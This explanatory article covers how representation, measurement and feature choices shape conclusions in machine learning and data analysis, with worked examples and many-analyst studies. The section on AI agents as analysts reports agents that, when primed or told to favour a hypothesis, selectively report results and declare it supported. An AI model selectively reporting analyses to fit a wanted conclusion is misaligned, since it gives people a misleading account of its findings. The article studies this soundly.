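# How much the choice of representation shapes conclusions, compared with the choice of algorithm

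## What counts as a representation, and what the claim says

In artificial intelligence and statistics, a representation is how someone writes a problem down before a procedure works on it. It covers what they measure, which properties of each case they record (the *features*), which concepts the rules may mention, and how they encode the data. *Formalisation* is turning an informal question, such as which patients need a bed tonight, into something a procedure can work on. A procedure that goes from recorded cases to a general rule or a prediction is a *learner*.

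Since at least the early 1980s, researchers have argued about how much of a result comes from the representation of the problem and how much from the algorithm. Some hold that representation matters more. Others point to general-purpose learners that do well on very different problems with little hand-built structure. They disagree partly because they do not always mean the same thing.

### Three ways to write thirty-seven

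The vision scientist David Marr gave a definition that suits most of the cases people argue about. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), he called a representation "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", together with an account of how the system does it. His example was numerals. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and converting between them loses nothing. But the Arabic numeral shows how the number breaks into powers of ten, while the binary numeral shows how it breaks into powers of two. Making some information explicit makes other information harder to see. In Arabic numerals, 1000 is easy to recognize as a power of ten, but recognizing 1024 as a power of two takes some work. In binary, 1024 is a one followed by ten zeros, so it is easy to recognize as a power of two, but 1000 becomes 1111101000,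 which is hard to recognize as a power of ten.

Marr used Roman numerals for a related point about arithmetic. Multiplying is easy enough in Arabic numerals or binary and miserable in Roman ones. (He went on to blame the numerals for the Romans' poor showing in mathematics, and placed Arabic mathematics before Rome, when it came centuries after. The computational point survives the bad history.)

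He also treated representation and algorithm as two choices made at the same stage. The designer of a cash register has to choose a way to write prices and a method for adding them, and the method depends heavily on how the prices are written. The method taught in school, adding the rightmost digits and carrying, needs place value, which Roman numerals lack. Even here it is awkward to ask which choice matters more, because the designer can't make one without the other.

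### Why a learner needs a bias at all

Thirty-seven times twelve is 444 in any numerals, but in learning the data do not fix the answer. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the argument in 1980, and it requires only counting. Suppose a learner's *hypothesis space*, the set of all rules it could output, contains every possible way of labelling every possible case. However many labelled cases the learner has seen, the rules that fit them all split exactly in half on any case it has not seen. This is because for each of these rules that labels the new case "yes", there is another that labels it "no" and agrees with the first everywhere else.

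*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a simple example. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to sort them into tasty and not tasty. After someone has tried six kinds, only four of the 256 ways fit the results. For each untried kind, two of those four classify it as tasty and two as not tasty. To predict whether an untried kind is tasty, the eater needs what Mitchell called a bias, which is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*). This is now usually called *inductive bias*.

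In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned the same idea into the no-free-lunch theorem. According to the theorem, every learner has the same average accuracy on cases it has not seen when all possible problems are given equal weight. With two labels that accuracy is 50 per cent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald check this for someone guessing on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be good. Of the eight possible histories, any fixed method of guessing makes no mistakes in one, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so "same as yesterday" does no better on average than "the opposite of yesterday".

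The equal weighting is the weak point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, and that Wolpert gave no good reason for assuming that. They still accept that, for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This more modest result needs no weighting. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a practical objection in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Real datasets compress far better than random ones, and they seem to share enough structure for one flexible learner that favours short descriptions to do well on many of them. In their experiments, networks designed for images still generalised when given tables about advertising clicks and airline delays.

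That is good evidence against the popular reading of the theorem, that every problem needs its own custom-made learner. It does not remove the need for bias, since a preference for short descriptions is itself a bias. Experience cannot supply a bias from scratch either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applies the counting argument to whole problems instead of single cases. After any number of solved problems, every possible next problem is still consistent with the record. A good track record therefore supports a bias only if we already expect new problems to resemble old ones. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), treats performance as a measure of how well a learner matches the problems it meets.

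### Where the bias sits

Gordon and desJardins distinguish two kinds of bias. *Representational bias* comes from the language in which the learner states its rules, including the available features and basic terms, and determines which rules the learner can consider. *Procedural bias* comes from how the learner searches among those rules and which one it settles on. Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrates both with the task of predicting a number. Allowing only straight-line functions is a representational bias. Choosing whether to penalise the absolute size of each error or its square is a procedural bias, and it can change the answer a good deal. For example, if the only rule allowed is "always predict the same number" and the data are 1, 2 and 9, minimising squared errors gives 4, the mean, while minimising absolute errors gives 2, the median.

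Turney, in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, adds that representational bias typically excludes rules while procedural bias typically ranks them. There are exceptions in both directions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a neural network's training procedure may only ever reach some of the functions the network could express, so the procedure excludes the others in practice. Representation can also affect ranking. If a procedure picks the simplest rule that fits, its choice depends on the language, because the language determines which rule counts as simplest. They conclude that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias.

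The division between representation and algorithm matters when judging a learning method's guarantees. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that somebody has chosen. Learning theory can then guarantee that the method will probably come close to the best rule in the set, but not that the set contains a good rule.

### A disc inside a ring

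A small example illustrates most of the dispute. Class A fills the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and class B fills the ring between radii 2 and 3. The learner gets the x and y coordinates of some labelled points and has to classify new ones.

A learner that can only draw one straight line cannot fully separate A from B. The points (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0) both belong to B, so the line would have to keep them on the same side. Their midpoint, the origin, would then be on that side too, but it belongs to A. If points come equally often from the two classes, and evenly across each region, the best possible line classifies about 68.5 per cent of them correctly.

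Changing either the representation or the learner easily fixes the problem. If the distance from the origin replaces x and y, the same kind of learner can classify every point correctly with one cut at 1.5. Another option is to keep x and y and change the learner to *nearest neighbour*, which gives each new point the label of the closest known example. Five examples are then enough: an A at the origin and a B at distance 2.5 in each of the four compass directions. The points closer to the A than to any B form a square whose sides are 1.25 from the origin. Its corners are 1.77 from the origin, so the square contains the whole disc and none of the ring.

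A bad representation would record only each point's direction from the origin. Both classes are spread evenly over all directions, so no learner could do better than chance.

| What the learner gets | One straight cut | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 68.5% | 100% |
| Distance from the origin | 100% | 100% |
| Direction from the origin | 50% | 50% |

Analysts can reach different but correct answers about which choice matters more, because they compare different options. An analyst who starts with x, y and a straight line, then switches to distance, gains 31.5 points and credits the representation. Her colleague starts with the same setup, switches to nearest neighbour, gains the same 31.5 points and credits the algorithm. Someone comparing distance with direction would report that the representation is worth 50 points and the learner nothing. Someone who already uses nearest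 neighbour and compares x and y with distance would report that the representation is worth nothing. Statisticians can apportion influence across a whole grid of representations and algorithms, but the result still depends on which options someone chose to include.

Given distances from the centre, nearest neighbour needs only one example of each class. Almost any two will do, because the halfway point between a distance below 1 and a distance between 2 and 3 always falls in the gap. Given x and y, two examples produce a straight boundary, which cannot separate the classes. But the table does not show that part of the problem was solved before the learner ran, since whoever supplied the distances had to know where the centre was.

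### Three claims that people run together

"The representation shapes the conclusion" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One claim is about reach, that the representation limits what a solver can conclude. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) states that in an unsuitable fixed language, a concept may be impossible to describe and so impossible to learn. The learner that gets only directions is in this position, and no amount of data will help it. Where the reach claim holds, it can be proved. The obvious remedy is a richer language, though the counting argument shows the drawback of a language that can express everything. The failure can be hard to notice. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026), whose author discloses that a language model generated the prose,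 argues that whatever an analyst leaves out of the specification never shows up as wider error bars, because the error bars are calculated within that specification. That is too strong for the disc and the ring, where a score of 50 per cent would reveal the failure. It fits better where the test data have the same gap.

A second claim, about ease, is that the representation affects how much work or data a solver needs to reach a conclusion it could reach anyway. Marr's numerals illustrate this, as does the difference between two examples and five. Gordon and desJardins imagine a problem with 200 features, each with 30 possible values, where an expert knows that only 50 of the features matter. Dropping the other 150 cuts the number of distinguishable cases from 30 to the power 200 to 30 to the power 50. This effect is a matter of degree, and it shrinks with faster machines or more data.

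The remaining claim concerns the verdict: two representations, the same evidence, opposite conclusions. Gordon and desJardins give a case with toy blocks. A small blue cube stays put on a table; a small red sphere rolls off. A learner that favours size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. A learner restricted to shape concludes that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit both observations. Then a small blue sphere arrives, and one learner predicts that it will stay while the other predicts that it will roll. Neither learner found its rule hard to state or hard to find. Putting the sphere on the table would settle that disagreement, but others would remain about blocks that nobody has tried. (Something similar happens with probabilities, where "equally likely" can mean different odds under different descriptions of the same unknown.)

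The verdict claim is the most ambitious of the three and the most natural reading of "shapes conclusions." A proof that no line separates the disc from the ring does not establish it. An experiment in which a strong learner recovers from a clumsy encoding is evidence about ease, so it does not refute the verdict claim.

### How a designer's habits get into the system

Ebtekar and colleagues pose a puzzle about a function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers in the same range. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the question is where it sends 0.

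Nearly everyone says 0. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the three observations equally well and gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and each of the nineteen possible answers is given by exactly the same number of them. The natural objection is that the cubic is contrived, whereas "return the same number" belongs to a small, tidy family, the 361 straight-line rules. Ebtekar and colleagues reply with a family of 361 cubics that contains the contrived rule. The two families are formally on a par, so the sense that only one of them is tailored to the data comes from the person looking.

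Suppose that person now builds a learner and, without much thought, lets it use straight lines but not cubics. The learner will answer 0. The designer's sense of what a sensible rule looks like now limits what the system can output, even though nobody explicitly programmed in the assumption that the world favours straight lines. This is what people mean when they complain that designers build their own habits of thought into their machines, and it requires no prejudice or carelessness. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the standard statistical theories as "effectively outsourcing" the choice to human design.

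The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that systems that build in "how we think we think" lose in the long run to general methods with more computing power. His claim is about performance, and results since then have mostly supported it. But general methods may still reflect their makers' habits. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn raise the possibility that people partly create the patterns these methods find, because people decide what data to collect and how to sort it. For example, an image classifier may receive only pixel colours, but people chose the categories used to train it. CIFAR-10, a standard training collection, contains 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each assigned to exactly one of ten categories, such as "cat" or "truck". The three researchers offer human choices about data as one of several possible explanations, and they concede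 that it works less well for text gathered from the internet, where people construct far less.

A bias in this sense need not be a mistake. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, define bias as a broken symmetry, as when a coin is biased without anyone having done anything wrong. They distinguish systematic inaccuracy, unequal treatment of groups, and departure from some ideal way of reasoning, because a system can have one without the others. Inductive bias breaks a symmetry among rules that fit the data equally well. Whether the result is accurate or fair depends on the world, and fairness needs a separate argument. Paul Utgoff called a bias *strong* if it allows few rules and *correct* if the true rule is among them, terms also used by Turney and by Gordon and desJardins. Recording only the distance from the origin is a very strong bias because it excludes every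 rule that mentions left or right. It is also correct for the disc and the ring, but the same learner will score 50 per cent if class A is the left half of a circle and class B the right half.

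## Choosing what to measure

Many questions people want to answer with data involve concepts that are not recorded directly, such as status, need or talkativeness. *Operationalisation* is the choice of a measurable quantity to stand for such a concept, such as the number of times other researchers have cited a scientist for her status. It comes before any algorithm, because an algorithm has no data to work on until someone decides what to record.

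The choice of measure also sets the standard by which people later judge the algorithm. A learner that predicts citations almost perfectly will score well when tested against more citations, even if citations are a poor guide to status. A badly chosen measure can therefore go unnoticed, unlike the useless representation in the example of the disc and the ring, which was clear from the score of 50 per cent.

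### Health costs and health needs

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so many of them use software to choose patients. One widely used product ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. This was reasonable, since sick people tend to cost more and insurers already have the bills.

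In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues checked the algorithm's scores against the records of nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital. The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions at the score that triggered automatic enrolment. The health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Ranking patients by predicted cost therefore placed many Black patients too low for how sick they were.

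The four researchers then trained three predictors of their own on the same records, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 27 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The share for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, fell in between. The researchers didn't vary the learning algorithm, so the comparison can't show whether the target or the algorithm matters more in general. But a more powerful algorithm trained on total cost would not have helped, because the better it predicted cost, the more closely its ranking would have followed the gap in spending.

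The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so the count probably still understates need among people with poor access to care. It is a better measure for this purpose, but the argument for it had to rely on reasons from outside the data.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same gap. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84 per cent. Regulators in New York told the manufacturer's parent company to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2021 some of the same researchers published an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organisations to write down what an algorithm should ideally predict and compare that with what it actually predicts.

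### Nineteen analysts and one forum

The cost case concerns one questionable measure in one product. To find out how much the choice of measure affects ordinary research, many competent people have to choose their own. The early *many-analyst* experiments, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data, mostly did not allow this. In the best known, 29 teams asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction, and nine found no significant effect. The organisers had already chosen red cards as the outcome and skin tone as the predictor. *Same data, different conclusions* (Schweinsberg, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone asking whether referees are racially biased could also have looked at yellow cards or offside calls.

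In their own experiment, Schweinsberg and colleagues let volunteer analysts choose their own measures. The data came from Edge, an invitation-only online forum where scientists debate, and covered 7,975 comments by 728 people over almost two decades, with 150 variables. The volunteers tested two hypotheses: that a woman takes part more actively when more women are in the discussion, and that higher-status people are more verbose. They worked on a platform that logged every command and prompted them to explain their choices, including why they rejected alternatives. Forty-nine people submitted work. After dropping reports that lacked detail or reproducible code, and others that contained errors, the researchers kept 29 analyses by 19 people.

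About half of the analysts who tested the status hypothesis measured status by academic job rank. Others used citations, the h-index (a combined measure of papers and citations), the rank of the person's university, or some mixture. For verbosity, some counted words and others counted characters, while one counted comments per year and another counted the conversations the person had joined. No two analysts used the same specification for either hypothesis.

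Fourteen analyses of the status hypothesis gave a result with a clear direction. Four found that higher-status people are significantly more verbose, three found that they are significantly less verbose, and seven found no significant difference. On women's participation, nine of fourteen analyses significantly supported the hypothesis and three significantly contradicted it.

Four of the status analyses help show where such reversals come from. All four analysts fitted a linear regression, so in the narrow sense they used the same algorithm.

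| Analyst | Measure of status | Measure of verbosity | Adjusted for | Higher status went with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Job rank | Average words in a conversation | Nothing | Less talk |
| 9 | Having a PhD, and rank of workplace | Average words per comment | Nothing | More talk |
| 12 | Job rank | Average words per comment | Gender, discipline | More talk |
| 23 | Job rank | Average characters per comment | Gender | Less talk |

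Analysts 6 and 9 differ mainly in their measures, which also affected whom they studied. Only people with academic posts have an academic job rank, which is probably why Analyst 6 had 297 people and Analyst 9 had 721. But Analysts 12 and 23 got opposite signs even though they measured status the same way and counting words is nearly the same as counting characters. Their disagreement must come mostly from other choices, such as how they grouped the data or whether they adjusted for discipline.

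Schweinsberg and colleagues separated these influences by running every sensible combination of the analysts' choices (a *multiverse analysis*) and calculating how much of the variation in results each choice explained. For the status hypothesis, the measure of status explained the most, at 4.5 per cent. The measure of verbosity explained 0.6 per cent and the type of statistical model 0.04 per cent. The two measures together explained 11.6 per cent, more than any other pair of choices. The measures therefore explained more than the statistical choices did, but still left almost nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

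A second method, which compared whole distributions of results, also ranked the measure of status first. The measure of verbosity dropped to fourth, behind the unit of analysis (comments, people or conversations) and the transformation of the data. For women's participation, the two measures ranked highest.

The ranking therefore supports the view that measures matter more than statistics, but the percentages are too small to support a strong version of it. The rate of reversals may also not generalise to other research. The organisers chose these two hypotheses from eleven partly because a pilot had produced especially scattered results for them. And across the multiverse, the results for status fell about evenly on either side of zero, which suggests that status has little or no effect on verbosity in this forum. When an effect is that small, a minor choice can easily change the sign of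 the estimate.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues in which 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The decisions that the organisers had identified left 95.2 per cent of the variance in results unexplained. Since the data were the same, the differences can only have come from what the teams did, so the organisers' list must have missed some of the teams' decisions or how they combine.

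### Was the question too vague?

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl objected to this line of research in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021). They reanalysed the red-card data and argued that the teams' results diverged mainly because the question was unclear, which led teams to interpret it differently and estimate different things. When Auspurg and Brüderl posed a clear question and defined exactly what to estimate, they found that results varied only within a narrow range.

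The objection applies even more strongly to the Edge experiment. "More verbose" could mean longer comments or more of them, and a busy professor might write fewer and longer ones. On this view, the analysts were answering different questions, so their answers did not conflict. That is a good reply to anyone who takes the scatter as proof that data analysis is arbitrary, but a weaker one to the claim that representation shapes conclusions, because somebody still has to choose among the questions. A reader who is told that high-status scientists talk more may never learn which question the analyst chose.

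Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested the objection directly. They had 146 research teams estimate, three times, the effect of DACA on the chance that an eligible person works full-time. DACA is a 2012 American programme that lets some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children work legally. In every stage, full-time meant usually working at least 35 hours a week. In the first stage, the teams otherwise chose their own approach. In the second, the organisers defined exactly who belonged to the affected and comparison groups and told the teams to compare how the two groups changed. In the third, the organisers kept that design and also supplied a dataset they had already cleaned.

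If vagueness caused the scatter, it should have shrunk in the second stage. It grew. The *interquartile range*, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the estimates, went from 3.1 percentage points to 4.0 and then down to 2.4. (These figures give more weight to more precise estimates. Without the weights they are 3.7, 4.3 and 2.7.)

The rise happened because many teams did not correctly implement the definition they were given. Each had to translate it into code, using the variables of a large government survey. By the organisers' table, only 47 of 145 teams matched the definition of the affected group in every detail, and in their text the share is lower, at 20 to 25 per cent. Some teams wrote "16 or under" for the age of arrival where the rule was "under 16". Some left out the requirement that eligible people are not citizens. A few apparently misread a code and included non-veterans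 where the rule required veterans. The teams that matched the definition tended to get larger estimates, close to what most teams would report in the third stage. Many of the rest stayed near the first-stage values, so the estimates formed two clusters and the middle band widened. The organisers also mistakenly left one eligibility rule, about schooling or military service, out of the first-stage instructions, so the definition changed between the first two stages.

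The fall in the third stage is less certain than it looks. None of the organisers' pre-planned tests found a statistically significant change in the variance of the estimates. The unweighted standard deviation, which is sensitive to extreme values, did not fall; it was 9.5 points in the first stage, 10.0 in the second and 10.1 in the third. Cleaner data brought the middle estimates closer together but did not reduce the outliers. The median estimate rose from 3.0 points in the first stage to 3.2 in the second and 5.0 in the third. For someone who wants to know what the programme did, a shift of that size matters at least as much as the spread of the estimates.

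The choice of statistical method had a modest effect on the estimates. Across the three stages, 82 per cent of analyses used linear regression. The choice of estimator, survey weights and standard errors together explained 16 per cent of the variation in estimates in the first stage, 7 per cent in the second and 2 per cent in the third.

The experiment partly answers Auspurg and Brüderl by showing that a precise question on paper is not enough, because analysts can still represent it differently in the data. But the teams that followed the definition exactly got similar results, as Auspurg and Brüderl would have predicted. The experiment also could not test their objection where it is strongest, on questions as loose as "are high-status people more verbose?", because the outcome was fixed at 35 hours from the start and nobody chose a measure of work.

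### AI agents as analysts

Many-analyst experiments are slow and expensive with human analysts. In 2026 several groups ran them with AI agents, language-model programs that write and run their own analysis code. Agents are cheap, and organisers can rerun them with one thing changed.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents, working separately, ten years of trading records for one large American stock-market fund. They asked the agents six questions about how the fund's market had changed, including whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it had risen by 6.1 per cent a year, while agents that measured it in shares typically found that it had fallen by 4.6 per cent a year. Both results are correct, because dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, and the fund's price nearly tripled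 over the period. Agents that chose the same measure of volume got almost the same result.

The other questions were less clear-cut:

| What had changed | Interquartile range (percentage points a year) | Most influential choice | Variance it explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| How far trades move the price | 10.3 | Which measure of price impact | 62% |
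| What dealers earn on a trade after the price moves | 5.3 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| How efficient the market is | 2.4 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| How much the price fluctuates | 0.5 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Gap between buying and selling quotes | 0.4 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |

The two widest disagreements came from the choice of measure. In the last row, a technical choice explains nearly all of the disagreement, but there was very little of it. That choice, taking logarithms, also changes how the quantity is written down, so it is hardly a pure choice of algorithm. On the question about efficiency, a small difference in measurement reversed the direction of the typical result. Among agents that tracked whether one price change predicts the next, those that ignored the sign of the relationship typically found a rise of 1.6 per cent a year, while those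 that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure needs a caveat because all 150 agents fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, the standard form of linear regression, so the estimation method could not explain any of the differences. In an earlier experiment on similar questions, 58 per cent of human teams calculated relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao suggest that the wording of their instructions may have steered the agents towards a trend line. A comparison between measure and algorithm depends on how much each could vary, as with the disc and the ring.

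Agreement among agents can be misleading for the same reason. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents based on OpenAI's models, 34 of them measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7. Someone consulting only those agents would have seen near-consensus that trading fell. Reading good work did not settle the choice between shares and dollars for the agents in the main experiment, which used Anthropic's models. After they read the five highest-rated reports, 87 per cent of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those using shares switched to dollars.

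Gao and Xiao also used agents to rework ten published studies under many defensible specifications. In one study, the conclusion held in 58 per cent of the specifications that kept the published definition of the outcome and in 2 per cent of those that used an alternative definition. In three others, the method of calculating statistical uncertainty mattered most. Across the ten, the effect mostly kept its direction but often lost its statistical significance. The agents could only propose alternatives that the original studies' files supported, so they could not test measures that nobody had collected.

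Two other groups fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, much as Auspurg and Brüderl recommend. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran about 5,000 agent analyses on three datasets, including the red-card data, and the agents still reached opposite conclusions. In one task they estimated whether people who watch more television news have policy positions that fit their stated ideology more or less closely. The estimates ran from negative to positive, even among analyses that passed an automated check. The quantity was only partly fixed in this task, because each agent still had to build a measure of "misalignment" from survey answers. Another task left much less room for such choices. It used a randomised trial of whether AI help makes programmers slower, with time taken as the outcome. Yet the share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported differed by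 66 percentage points between those told it was implausible and those urged to look for support. That disagreement came mainly from how agents searched, which is closer to procedural bias than to a choice of measure. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one human red-card team, and the resulting estimates clustered around that team's estimate.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found something similar by telling agents only what to believe, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state, and asking for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew with each round and widened again when the agents picked the model to report. On the immigration question, it reached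 72 per cent of the gap between human teams with opposing views. Some of the gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link. Gaps of a similar kind also remained when they fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, so freedom to choose the measure cannot be the only cause.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result on the same immigration question. When they told agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the average estimate barely moved. The experiments used different models, but the reporting rules may matter more. Agents in the earlier experiment had to report a single model out of 100, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates each agent produced.

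An explicit instruction to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code runs that declared it supported from 10 per cent to 90 per cent, while the estimates changed only slightly. For Codex, OpenAI's agent, the number rose from three runs in twenty to five. Before looking at results, some agents had written down a rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. Such a rule operationalises the word "supported". Under the new instruction, 12 of the 20 Claude Code plans contained no rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

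## Choosing the features

After deciding what to predict, people have to choose what information about each case to give the learner. This involves *feature selection*, which means keeping some recorded columns and dropping others, and *feature generation*, which means computing new columns from old ones, such as a ratio or a count. *Towards Data-Centric AI* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the two core tasks in preparing tables, and practitioners usually call the two together *feature engineering*.

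A column computed from the other columns in a table adds no new information. If it improves predictions, the learner must have been unable to work it out, or must have needed more data to do so. Evidence about feature engineering therefore bears mostly on the claim that representation affects how easy learning is.

### A ratio that nobody supplied

Suppose a bank has these four loans, and borrowers default whenever their repayments exceed half their income.

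| Borrower | Monthly income | Monthly repayments | Repayments ÷ income | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 1,200 | 400 | 0.33 | No |
| C | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | No |
| D | 3,200 | 1,800 | 0.56 | Yes |

A *decision tree* sorts cases into groups by comparing one column at a time with a cut-off. If the bank supplies the ratio, the tree needs one cut, at 0.5. Without the ratio, no single cut on income or repayments separates the defaulters, but the tree can still classify all four loans correctly with three. It divides the borrowers at an income of 2,000, then cuts repayments at 500 in the poorer group and at 1,500 in the richer one.

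Those cuts only approximate the real rule. A borrower who earns 1,800 and repays 700 is safe, with a ratio of 0.39, but the tree predicts a default. On a graph of repayments against income, the real boundary is a sloping line, while a tree's boundary has only horizontal and vertical pieces. The result is a staircase, and each step leaves a small triangle of borrowers on the wrong side. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 4,000 and repayments from 0 to 2,000, a tree with n groups gets at least 1/(2n) of borrowers wrong. That is 12.5 per cent for four groups, 5 per cent for ten and 1 per cent for fifty, and every group needs its own borrowers in the data. The tree also can't continue the slope beyond the range of its data. Someone who earns 8,000 and repays 2,000 has a ratio of 0.25, but the three-cut tree predicts a default.

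A learner that draws one straight line, which did badly on the disc and the ring, could solve this problem exactly from income and repayments, because the boundary is straight. Whether the bank should compute the ratio depends on which learner it uses. The same is true of counts. Heaton (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling*, found that a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, failed to reproduce a count over 50 yes-or-no columns. A tree would need a branch for every combination, whereas a neural network can add the columns up.

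Modern tree libraries add together hundreds of trees, which makes the steps finer. But *TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) found that tree-based models did much worse than other models on datasets with known arithmetic patterns, and that adding the arithmetic as features improved neural networks as well as tree-based models. The learner's settings also matter. XGBoost, a popular tree library, can limit each level or split of a tree to a random share of the columns. *Intra-tree Column Subsampling Hinders XGBoost Learning of Ratio-like Interactions* (2026) reports that this makes ratios harder to learn, which makes sense, since a tree has to split on both columns to approximate a ratio.

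### Ten Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website where companies post data and offer prizes for the best predictions. It suits this question because skilled people have already spent months on the features, and many published what they did. In *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024) started with 77 competitions that used tables and had at least 1,000 participants. They kept ten, and the largest group they dropped was 32 competitions that depended on the timing of events. For each of the ten, they rebuilt the data preparation of an entry that had finished 15th or better.

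They then ran seven models. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost add up the predictions of many decision trees, ResNet, FTTransformer and MLP-PLR are neural networks, and GRANDE is a hybrid of the two. They also ran AutoGluon, which automatically tries many models and combines them. Each model was run on the experts' version of the data and on a standard version, prepared by doing little more than filling in missing values and dropping constant columns. Kaggle still scores late entries against the hidden answers, so the researchers could place every result on the original leaderboard. A position of 0.99 means the top 1 per cent.

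These are the averages over the ten competitions after thorough tuning of each model's settings:

| Model | Standard features | Expert features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| LightGBM | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| MLP-PLR | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| FTTransformer | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| GRANDE | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| ResNet | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

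With expert features, every model improved and the ranking changed. CatBoost's clear lead disappeared, and the gap between first and sixth place shrank from 0.27 to 0.09. The choice among the six better models therefore mattered much less, though ResNet stayed far behind. On four of the ten competitions, however, a model or AutoGluon reached the top with standard features. In a product classification competition, AutoGluon's score fell from 0.996 to 0.983 when it used the expert features.

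Ratios and other arithmetic appeared in only two of the ten expert solutions. Features built from categories were more common and produced the largest changes. A column such as "type of car" holds labels, and most learners need numbers. *One-hot encoding* gives each label its own yes-or-no column. *Target encoding* replaces each label with the average outcome among the training cases that have it. In a competition run by the insurer Porto Seguro, one-hot encoding took XGBoost from 0.69 to 0.99. In another, run by BNP Paribas Cardif, target encoding took the same learner from 0.40 to 0.99. The competitions needed different encodings, so changing the default could not have fixed the problem for both.

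CatBoost scored 1.00 on the Cardif data without the experts' features. Its training procedure already replaces category labels with counts and outcome averages, and it combines labels from several columns. Tschalzev and colleagues conclude that its success in recent benchmarks comes at least partly from this built-in feature engineering, which also explains why it gained so little from the experts. An analyst who ranks CatBoost above XGBoost on standard data is therefore partly comparing representations, even if the results are presented as a comparison of algorithms.

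The researchers fitted a regression to 546 leaderboard results to separate the effects of features, tuning and model choice. Expert features improved an entrant's result by 0.20, thorough tuning by 0.13 and the choice of model by 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The last figure measures the gain from switching from CatBoost, already a strong choice, to whichever model did best. Switching from CatBoost to ResNet on standard features worsens the result by 0.35. The researchers also calculated that an entrant who always used CatBoost, but could choose the best features and settings, would have averaged a place in the top 3 per cent, compared with the top 14.5 per cent for one who always used standard features but could choose any of the models.

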